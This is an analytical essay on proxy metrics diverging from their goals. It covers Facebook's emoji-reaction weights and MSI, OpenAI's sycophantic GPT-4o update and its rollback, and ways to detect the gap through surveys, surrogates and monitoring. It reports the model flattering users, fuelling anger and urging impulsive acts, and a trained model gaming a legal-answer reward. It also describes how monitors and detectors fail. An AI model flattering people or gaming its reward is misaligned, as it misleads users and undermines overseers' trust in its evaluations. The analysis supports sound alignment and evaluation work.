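Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button, including "love" and "angry", and from 2017 counted each as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) trace the history of these weights in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The theory was that a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like and so shows a stronger response. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg once advised a user to express dislike with the angry button, although that would have made Facebook show similar posts more often.

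In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, toxic posts and misinformation about politics and health. Angry reactions were rare overall, at 429 million a week according to a 2020 document, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At five points each, they would have supplied about 2 billion points a week, compared with 63 billion from likes and 55 billion from love. But they could determine how far a post spread if they were concentrated on it.

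The scores also had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, but some scored as much as a billion. When Facebook's software judged a post harmful, it could halve the score, which was enough to push an ordinary post far down the feed but would still leave a post with a billion points at the top. Kwa and colleagues' result on bounded rewards suggests that capping the scores would be a partial remedy. Extra weight for favoured formats added to the problem. Live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts, until Facebook capped its weight at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

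### Why the repairs took years

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | All emoji reactions fall from five likes to four |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook stops favouring political and health posts for the comments and shares it expects further down a chain of reshares |
| 2020 | All emoji reactions fall to one and a half likes |
| September 2020 | "Angry" falls to zero, while "love" and "sad" rise to two likes |
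| August 2021 | Tests expand in which predicted comments and shares count for less on political posts |
| July 2022 | The change for political posts applies worldwide |

Staff had proposed several of these steps earlier. In 2019, managers considered assigning different values to different emotions but rejected the idea at the last minute. A proposal later that year to reduce the value of anger also failed.

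The clearest explanation for the delay comes from an April 2020 memo by Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem. She had asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to how reshares were treated beyond politics, health and a few high-risk countries. She reported that he was willing to test it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Under that rule, the company would reject any fix that substantially lowered MSI, even though MSI was the score that needed fixing. A change that prevented 1,000 hostile comments between friends could lower the score by 30,000 points, which would count as harm if the company judged changes by the total.

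After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Despite the fear of a trade-off, users' activity was unaffected. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes Facebook made to the formula at the same time, such as no longer counting single-character comments, which people had posted to push items up the feed. The choice of weight was also not purely technical, since staff had consulted the communications department on whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable", according to a document that Metz quotes.

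Facebook eventually stopped using predicted comments and shares to uprank political posts, rather than removing only a badly chosen weight. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal document on the 2021 change: "We take away all weight by which we uprank a post" based on those predictions. In *Political Content in Feeds*, a post that Meta updated as the tests went on, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) report that people who experienced the change said they saw less content they did not find valuable.

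Meta's wider effort to reduce political content also had drawbacks. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes a later Wall Street Journal article reporting that complaints about misinformation rose and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. According to The Washington Times (2023), Meta dropped its more extreme measures after finding they were less popular.

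Meta may since have undone part of the repair. In January 2025 it announced another approach to politics, and its *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, commits it to treating political content "more like other types of content". The policy does not specify whether predicted comments and shares count again. Iyer (2025), who worked at Meta for more than four years, asked whether they would in *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*. He considers this question more important than the fact-checking programme that Meta ended at the same time.

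### Facebook's answer to its critics

Facebook disputed journalists' account of these documents. A spokeswoman said MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. A spokesman, Andy Stone, argued that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with this.

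In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, rejected the charge that the company ignores inconvenient research. He wrote that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, and that the newspaper had quoted selectively. The post responds to the whole series of articles and does not discuss MSI.

The experiment by Guess and colleagues supports Stone's point, since three months without the usual ranking did not change people's polarisation. However, it did not cover what politicians chose to write. Backstrom is right that exploitation was predictable, but an employee had predicted it, and the company took about three years to remove the weight. The documents also show that Facebook acted on some of its research, as Clegg maintained. They most strongly support a narrower criticism than the one he answered, that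 managers knew parts of the metric were working against its purpose and made fixes conditional on their effect on engagement.

### How users' approval entered ChatGPT's training

OpenAI's case unfolded over far less time than Facebook's and involved no publishers or politicians. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI intended the update to make the assistant more helpful. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

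The company trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals measure things such as whether the model's answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals determine what the model learns.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI defends the idea because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

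This can happen when each change looks harmless on its own. In a hypothetical example, someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal that tracks approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

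Suppose two separate changes each move 20% of the weight towards approval. Training still favours honesty after either change alone, but it favours flattery after both. A team that tested the changes one at a time would approve both, and the primary signal would be as accurate as before.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part". It published neither the weights nor a comparison of models trained with and without each change. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so the return to normal behaviour does not show which of them was responsible.

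### Good test results and a doubtful feeling

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide.

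A more basic problem with the A/B test was that it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, when training had just taught the model to earn thumbs-ups. It also measured which of two answers people preferred and how much they used the model. The test could confirm that the training had worked, but a flattering model would also pass. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a longer test of the same kind might have favoured the update too.

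OpenAI's employees also tried out the model by hand, in what they called "vibe checks". They had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it was not on the list of things to look for. Some testers worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions because its figures showed that users in the test had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

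The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched early use and internal signals, including feedback from users. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. The new model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

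OpenAI says its A/B test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, but doesn't explain why two days of general use revealed the problem when the test had not. It gives no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice in those few days.

On 2 May the company promised to change how it approves updates:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
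- Launch tests will include sycophancy, and OpenAI will broaden its offline tests and improve its A/B tests.
- Testing by hand will carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

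The first promise matters most because it addresses the decision that OpenAI got wrong. A new sycophancy test would probably have caught this update, but the next failure may be one that nobody has written a test for. The promise is also hard to keep, because testers will often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that blocks every such launch will release very little. OpenAI published no rule for deciding when testers' impressions should outweigh the metrics.

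### Metric, weight or decision rule

| | Facebook | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| First doubts inside the company | When it set the reaction weights | Before launch |
| Test results | More daily users, slightly more top satisfaction ratings | Good offline results, users liked it |
| Who found the fault | Staff, publishers and political parties | Expert testers, then monitoring and user feedback |
| Time to a major correction | Over two and a half years for the angry reaction, four and a half for political posts | Three days from full release to rollback |

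Facebook's staff detected the problem within a year of the 2018 change, so most of the delay came afterwards, partly because the problem was harder to fix than OpenAI's. OpenAI could go back to a model from the week before. By 2019, publishers and political parties had adapted to Facebook's new formula, and the old one had come with the decline in engagement that the company was trying to stop. Flattery is also visible in a single reply, whereas Facebook's staff had to compare large numbers of posts to establish that the ranking favoured anger.

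The two companies also made different kinds of mistake. Facebook's metric counted every comment as a good sign, whatever it said. Lowering the weight on comments would have reduced the harm without correcting this flaw, and Facebook eventually stopped using the signal for political posts. The weight on the angry reaction was a more limited error, which a single change could fix. In OpenAI's account, the thumbs data were useful but the signals were poorly balanced. If so, a smaller weight on the thumbs data might have kept the benefit, as in the business plan example, where the honest answer scores higher as long as approval has less than a third of the weight.

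Both companies also had a faulty decision rule. Facebook judged fixes by their effect on MSI, and OpenAI used user approval to decide whether a model trained on user approval was good enough. Neither company could have solved this by collecting more of the same data. The useful warnings came from people who looked at the content itself. At Facebook, these were employees who read what was spreading on the platform, and at OpenAI, they were testers who talked to the new model.

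### How much two cases can prove

In both cases, the evidence for a causal link is uneven. Facebook's holdout group provides good evidence that the ranking had very little effect on individual users, on average, over six months. There is no comparison group for its effect on publishers and parties. To measure that effect, Facebook would have needed to change the ranking in randomly chosen countries and compare what people wrote there with what people wrote elsewhere. To measure the effect of each change to its model, OpenAI would have needed to train several versions, each without one of the changes.

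The cases are even weaker evidence of how common such failures are. They became public because a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, took documents from Facebook, and because ChatGPT's flattery was too obvious to miss. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. One is known to have failed, which might suggest a high rate, but the total number of failures is unknown because an update that made the model only slightly more sycophantic would have passed the same tests and not been withdrawn. To estimate the rate, a company would have to examine a random sample of its past launches, including those that seemed to go well, for harm that its launch metrics did not measure.

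## Surveys and monitoring as ways to detect the gap

Reviewing past launches reveals harm only after it has happened. While a system is running, its makers can also survey users, predict long-term results from early ones and set alerts on their own data. These methods detect some kinds of value drift well and miss others almost completely.

### Questions about a single item

An *item-level survey* asks a user about one post, video or answer, for example whether it was worth their time. Platforms show the question to randomly chosen people, whereas likes and complaints come mostly from a small share of very active users. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms said they used such surveys.

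Someone who sees thousands of posts may answer a question about only one of them. Platforms therefore train a model to predict the missing replies, as YouTube does with its star ratings. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual replies. If both follow bell curves, a model with that correlation will correctly guess which of two random posts gets the better reply 56% of the time. This is enough to improve a feed that ranks a great many posts, because many of the errors cancel out, but the predictions are a poor guide to whether a particular user liked a particular post. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, and several platforms found that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics.

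Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model of this kind for short videos. Meta asks some viewers how well a video matches their interests. When its older rules of thumb classed a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. The new model's matches are right 63.2% of the time, so more than a third are still wrong. Its inputs include the ranking system's existing predictions of what users will do, and features of their behaviour and of the video. If two people behave the same way towards similar videos but one regrets the time spent, the model will give both nearly the same score.

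Such regret seems to be common. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864. Many described clicking on something out of curiosity and continuing after realising they didn't want it, which the researchers call "tolerance". A platform's logs usually record this as a successful click. The surveys helped the researchers interpret behaviour that suggested tolerance among people who hadn't been surveyed. When they changed how the training data labelled this behaviour on a video platform with millions of users, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%.

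Small changes in wording can alter survey answers. Workshop participants reported that asking users whether a post makes them angry often gives significantly different results from asking whether it would anger people in general. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding", to separate mildly pleased users from delighted ones.

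A company can also influence the result through its choice of wording. Several platforms tried different questions until they found ones whose answers matched quality scores they already used. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can then use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial decision about what to demote. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. The answers may still be useful for ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook reduced views of misinformation by 12% when it added predicted "worth your time" replies to its ranking of political posts. But if a company picks a question because the answers agree with its quality scores, that agreement is not independent evidence that the scores are right.

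### Questions about the whole experience

A *user-level survey* covers users' experience of the platform in general. Meta ran one called TRIPS, the "tracking reach of integrity problems survey", on Facebook and Instagram. It measured the percentage of users who reported experiences such as bullying, unwanted nudity or misinformation in the previous seven days. Software that labels posts can't replace these questions, because the same remark may be a joke from a friend or harassment from a stranger. Ranking and product changes can affect the answers. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying users reported less severe but no less common.

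TRIPS focused on experiences that broke Meta's rules. In 2021 Instagram's researchers ran a broader survey on bad experiences, described in an internal slide deck that became public through a court case (Instagram, 2024). The survey covered 22 problems and asked each person about five of them, chosen at random. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* reports almost 240,000 respondents.

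Of these, 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five problems in the past week. The share was 54.1% among those aged 13 to 15 and 31.2% among those aged 45 or over. The list included crashes and too many advertisements as well as bullying and unwanted sexual advances, so the total is not a measure of serious harm. It also leaves out anyone who had experienced only problems that the survey did not ask them about.

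Complaints capture only a small share of users' bad experiences. Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and later advised Instagram. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that 51% of Instagram users had a bad experience each week, 1% of those users reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it removed. Out of 100,000 users, this means 51,000 with a bad experience, 510 reports and about ten removals. Some of this gap is harmless, since some bad experiences, such as a crash, involve no offending post to report. But Bejar also said that during his earlier time at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not break its rules. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. A count of rule-breaking posts would miss nearly all of these problems.

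Surveys of experience have their own errors. Instagram's researchers first estimated that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week, and later lowered the figure to 13%. Such surveys are also slow. The researchers stopped collecting answers on 8 July 2021, finished weighting the data in late August and were still analysing it in September. A company can use a survey like this to judge half a year's work, but the results would come too late to decide on a launch next week.

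### How many answers a test needs

Broad measures of satisfaction or trust are hard to use even when the answers arrive quickly. People differ greatly in how they feel about a company, and a single ranking change usually affects those feelings very little. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a power of 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, a comparison of two equal groups needs about

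people per group = 15.7 / d²,

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations (SD).

| Effect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 |
| 0.005 SD | 628,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures, such as well-being or attitudes towards the company, by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. If 2% of people answer a survey, a test for an effect of 0.02 standard deviations requires nearly two million invitations per group. Facebook's staff therefore found measures of sentiment too noisy for everyday decisions, and only the largest platforms are likely to detect changes in them.

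Narrower questions are easier to use because a product change can have a larger effect on the answers. One platform at the workshop had found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but had found it very difficult to improve general well-being. Instagram's 2021 survey compared ordinary users with a holdout group and aimed to detect differences of one percentage point. For a problem that affects 10% of people, detecting a difference that small takes nearly 15,000 answers per group. Since each person answered questions about five of the 22 problems, Instagram would have needed about 65,000 people in each group. From the comparison, Instagram found that the half-year's changes had reduced complaints about violent images and difficulty posting, but increased concern about privacy.

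An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a change makes 1% of users worse off by 0.5 SD and affects nobody else. The average effect is then 0.005 SD, and an ordinary test needs 628,000 people per group to detect it. If the company knew which users were at risk, it could detect the harm with 63 of them in each group. Diet videos, for example, may be fine for most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder. The company must decide in advance which subgroups to examine, because if it checks 100 subgroups that the change doesn't affect, it should expect about five false alarms.

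Tests can also miss small harms that affect everyone, and these can accumulate. If twenty launches each lower satisfaction by 0.005 SD, a test with 39,000 people per group has only about a one in ten chance of detecting any given drop. If the effects add up, satisfaction is 0.1 SD lower after the twentieth launch. Comparison with a holdout group that received none of the changes would reveal this decline with about 1,600 answers on each side. A company that only tests launches individually can therefore approve all of them while satisfaction falls substantially.

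### Predicting long-term outcomes from early ones

Surrogate metrics let a company make decisions without waiting a year for each result. The simplest kind, which Sigerson and colleagues call an "autosurrogate", is the early effect on a metric, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. For example, a team might assume that the effect on visits after a year will be half the effect after two weeks. A *surrogate index* combines several early measures. The team uses past data to train a model that predicts the long-term outcome from these measures, applies it to everyone in a new experiment and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

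This works only under strong assumptions, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out. *Surrogacy* means that a product change affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures the team has recorded. *Comparability* means that the relation between the early measures and the long-term outcome is the same in the past data as in the new experiment. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) adds that the users and the kinds of change must also be similar in both.

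Suppose past data show that people who watch 10% more are one percentage point more likely to still be subscribers a year later. A team introduces autoplay, viewing rises by 10%, and the index predicts a gain of one point. If autoplay also annoys people in a way that viewing time does not reflect, and this lowers the share who stay by two points, the true result is a loss of one point. Viewing time is then not a valid surrogate for retention, and a larger sample would make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

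The second assumption, comparability, can fail when people adapt to the metric, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A model might have learned from past data that users who write many comments tend to stay. If creators start asking for comments because they think the ranking rewards commenting, a comment no longer indicates as much interest, and the old model will overestimate retention. The more a company relies on a surrogate, the more reason it has to check whether the surrogate still predicts the long-term outcome.

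A surrogate can also be right on average but wrong for some users. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes scoring an existing proxy's reliability and looking for the groups where it fails. In experiments that compare several versions, choosing the one with the best result tends to exaggerate its effect. If twenty versions have no real effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5%, the best will appear to gain about 0.9%. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* recommends using one part of the data to choose the version and another to measure its effect. It also argues that companies need long holdouts to confirm that decisions based on proxies bring the expected benefit, but most platforms do not run them for longer than a business quarter.

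### Asking people whether they will come back

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a recent attempt to find a better early measure by combining a survey with a prediction of retention. Immediately after a recommended video, Meta researchers asked users how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. The researchers collected 63,708 replies in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They asked separate groups whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests.

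The researchers then tried to predict which users would return to watch videos the next day. A model without survey data was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%, while neither of the other two questions made a significant difference. For people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%.

To use the question in ranking, they trained a second model to predict the reply for every user and video. It learned from clear positive and negative answers and ignored neutral ones. The platform promoted a video if the predicted chance of a positive reply was above 76%, demoted it if the chance was below 38%, and left the rest alone. In a 14-day A/B test, visits per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026%, or roughly one extra visit for every 3,300. Negative feedback fell by about 1.5% and reports of bad content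 by about 1.4%.

These results show that the question helps predict whether users return in the short term. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day return and a two-week test cannot establish longer-term value to users. The improvements in negative feedback are encouraging but not fully independent evidence, because the second model used signs of negative feedback as inputs.

The question has another limitation that a longer test would not remove. Someone who can't stop watching a certain kind of video might honestly answer that they are very likely to return for more. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such a person may keep coming back after longer sessions have begun to make them worse off. "Worth your time" may therefore have failed to predict return because it is a poor question, or because satisfaction and next-day return are different things. A company that keeps only the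 survey questions that best predict return may discard the ones that could reveal a gap between use and value.

### Dashboards that stay green

Monitoring a deployed system usually means tracking errors, response times, accuracy and changes in the data, with an alarm if a figure leaves its normal range. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes how all of these can look normal while a system fails. In one case, a ranking system was supposed to show relevant and useful content. Click rates rose, its accuracy score stayed stable and the infrastructure worked. But the system showed more sensational and repetitive items, people clicked on them, and each round of training reinforced the pattern. Retention and user trust declined, but nobody noticed for several weeks.

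Part of the reason was organisational. One team watched the model's accuracy, while others checked retention and the quality of visits less often and on separate dashboards. Nobody was responsible for comparing accuracy with the other measures. Pandey suggests monitoring the gap itself, for example by checking whether items with high click rates also have high long-term value.

The account rests on Pandey's experience with large systems and gives no figures from them. The tests in the paper use artificial data, and none simulates this kind of drift directly. The closest one narrows a system's output from 20 categories to eight and then three over five weeks, while accuracy stays between 0.86 and 0.88. A count of different categories fell as soon as the narrowing began. Entropy, which reflects how evenly the output is spread across categories, dipped in the third week but returned to 0.973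 in the fourth, slightly above its first-week level, although the system still used only eight categories. An alarm based on entropy alone could therefore have stopped while the problem continued.

There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, of which 78 presented an approach or a tool. Of these 78, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring on a live system. Naveed and colleagues also found that monitoring relies on proxies, and they recommend checking these against direct evaluations of a sample. For example, a support chatbot's makers might track how many conversations end without a request for a human agent. To learn whether these customers got help or gave up, they would have to read some of the conversations or call the customers.

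How often to run these checks depends on how quickly the proxies become unreliable. In payment systems, it can take 120 to 180 days to learn for certain which transactions were fraudulent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) suggests checking some true outcomes at intervals of less than 30 days instead of waiting for all of them. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing in other fields. Recommender systems are harder to check than payment systems because their makers never learn for certain whether a user's time was well spent.

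### An alarm based on correlation

If a company has direct evaluations of even a small sample, it can test whether its metric still tracks them. In their legal experiment, Sahoo and Shenk did this throughout training by calculating the correlation between the proxy score and the correctness score over the most recent 128 points. A correlation near 1 means that answers with higher scores are usually better, and a value near 0 means that the score doesn't indicate which answers are better.

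Suppose a support chatbot gets an automatic score for each answer, and human auditors rate five answers a month for helpfulness. The company wants an alarm when the correlation between the scores and the ratings falls below 0.5.

| Month | Automatic scores | Auditors' ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 0.8 |
| June | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | −0.3 |

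The average automatic score rises from 3 to 5, but the auditors' average stays at 3, and they no longer prefer the answers with the highest automatic scores. These differences trigger the alarm in June.

Five answers are far too few for a real alarm, because chance alone could easily produce this fall. Even with 128 pairs, an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.36 to 0.62. Sahoo and Shenk's correlation ended at −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero. It had been near zero for much of the training, so an alarm triggered only by a sharp fall might never have gone off. The company also needs to set a minimum level for the correlation.

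A stable correlation can also hide a general decline. If the auditors had lowered every rating by one point in March, the correlation would still have been 0.8, so the company should track the average rating too. A falling correlation does not always mean harm. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case with two bell curves, the correlation among selected items weakens while stricter selection continues to improve them. The alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, usually by reading the answers.

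Sahoo and Shenk also tried an alarm that measures how far gains in the proxy exceed gains in correctness. They set its baseline from how the two scores moved together during the first tenth of training. This works if the metric starts out sound and later drifts, but their metric rewarded the wrong things from the beginning. A deployed system has the same problem if its makers start monitoring only after the gap has opened, because the baseline will already include the gap.

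### When the detector fails as well

Any measure used to detect the gap is itself a proxy for the target value. If watch time stops tracking satisfaction, a company can survey its viewers, predict their replies and rank videos by those predictions. The predictions may then stop tracking satisfaction too, and the company would need another measure to detect that.

Meta already uses its survey on Reels for ranking as well as measurement. In an A/B test with more than ten million users, adding predicted survey replies to the ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ratings by 6.84%. Users gave these ratings themselves, so they are better evidence than a rise in the model's own predictions would be. But the model was trained to predict answers to essentially the same question, so the test mainly confirms that it learned to do so. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%,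 but this is an improvement only if engagement tracks value.

A detector can fail even if nobody optimises it. Sahoo and Shenk's reward encouraged empty displays of expertise. To detect these, they scored how much each response looked like a lawyer's work, but left this score out of the reward. During training, the average score still rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1. Nearly every response ended up close to the maximum, so the score could no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It depended mainly on length, which the training also increased. They conclude that a detector must be structurally independent of the metric it checks. Leaving it out of training is not enough if it measures the same features as the metric.

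One response to this problem is to keep some measures out of optimisation and make them as different from the metric as possible. Sahoo and Shenk's experiment supports this, though it used only one small model and one training run. Checking whether the model still gave an answer at all revealed a collapse that the other scores obscured. A measure can also be optimised outside training. If a company runs thousands of tests and launches only the versions that do well on a satisfaction survey, it is optimising for the survey by selection. This pressure is probably weaker than training on the survey directly, but the results will still look better than they are because of the winner's curse.

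There is also the practical objection that a measure with no goal attached might stay accurate but have no effect on anyone's decisions. Bejar told the senators that at Meta "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist", and that staff had concrete incentives to move the metrics their managers set. He wants regulators to require companies to set goals based on the harm that teenagers report, and to publish the figures. But once managers reward staff for improving a measure, staff could change the survey instead of the experience. An outside body that chose the questions and drew the sample would make this harder, and managers could still be held to the result.

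Rotating the measures should also make them harder to exploit, since nobody can prepare for a question they don't expect. The evidence for this is much thinner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on updating a score assumes that people know which attribute currently matters most, and they don't test a rotating set of detectors. Rotation also conflicts with the need for consistent wording. If a company replaces "worth your time" with another question and the average falls, it can't tell whether users are less happy or the new question tends to get lower scores. Instagram wanted its survey to be consistent so that it could track progress every six months. A company could keep a few questions fixed and draw the rest from a large pool, but it would need more responses, because fewer people would see each question in the pool.

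Finally, a company can let people block a launch on their own judgement. Pandey's framework allows a low score to stop a deployment automatically, but developers who know the threshold may work to pass it. People can notice a fault that no score measures, as OpenAI's testers did before the sycophantic update. That is only one case, though, and it became known because the testers turned out to be right; nobody has published how often such doubts prove unfounded.

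When few launches are harmful, most of the testers' objections can be false alarms, even if the testers are fairly accurate. Suppose one launch in ten is harmful, and testers object to 80% of the harmful launches and 20% of the others. In 100 launches, they will object to eight harmful ones and 18 harmless ones, so fewer than a third of their objections will be correct. A company that cancelled every launch they objected to would lose many good ones. It could instead delay the launch and examine the specific concern, which would have given OpenAI time to test for sycophancy. Testers will still miss faults that they enjoy. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering advice more highly, and there is no obvious reason why a company's own staff would respond differently.
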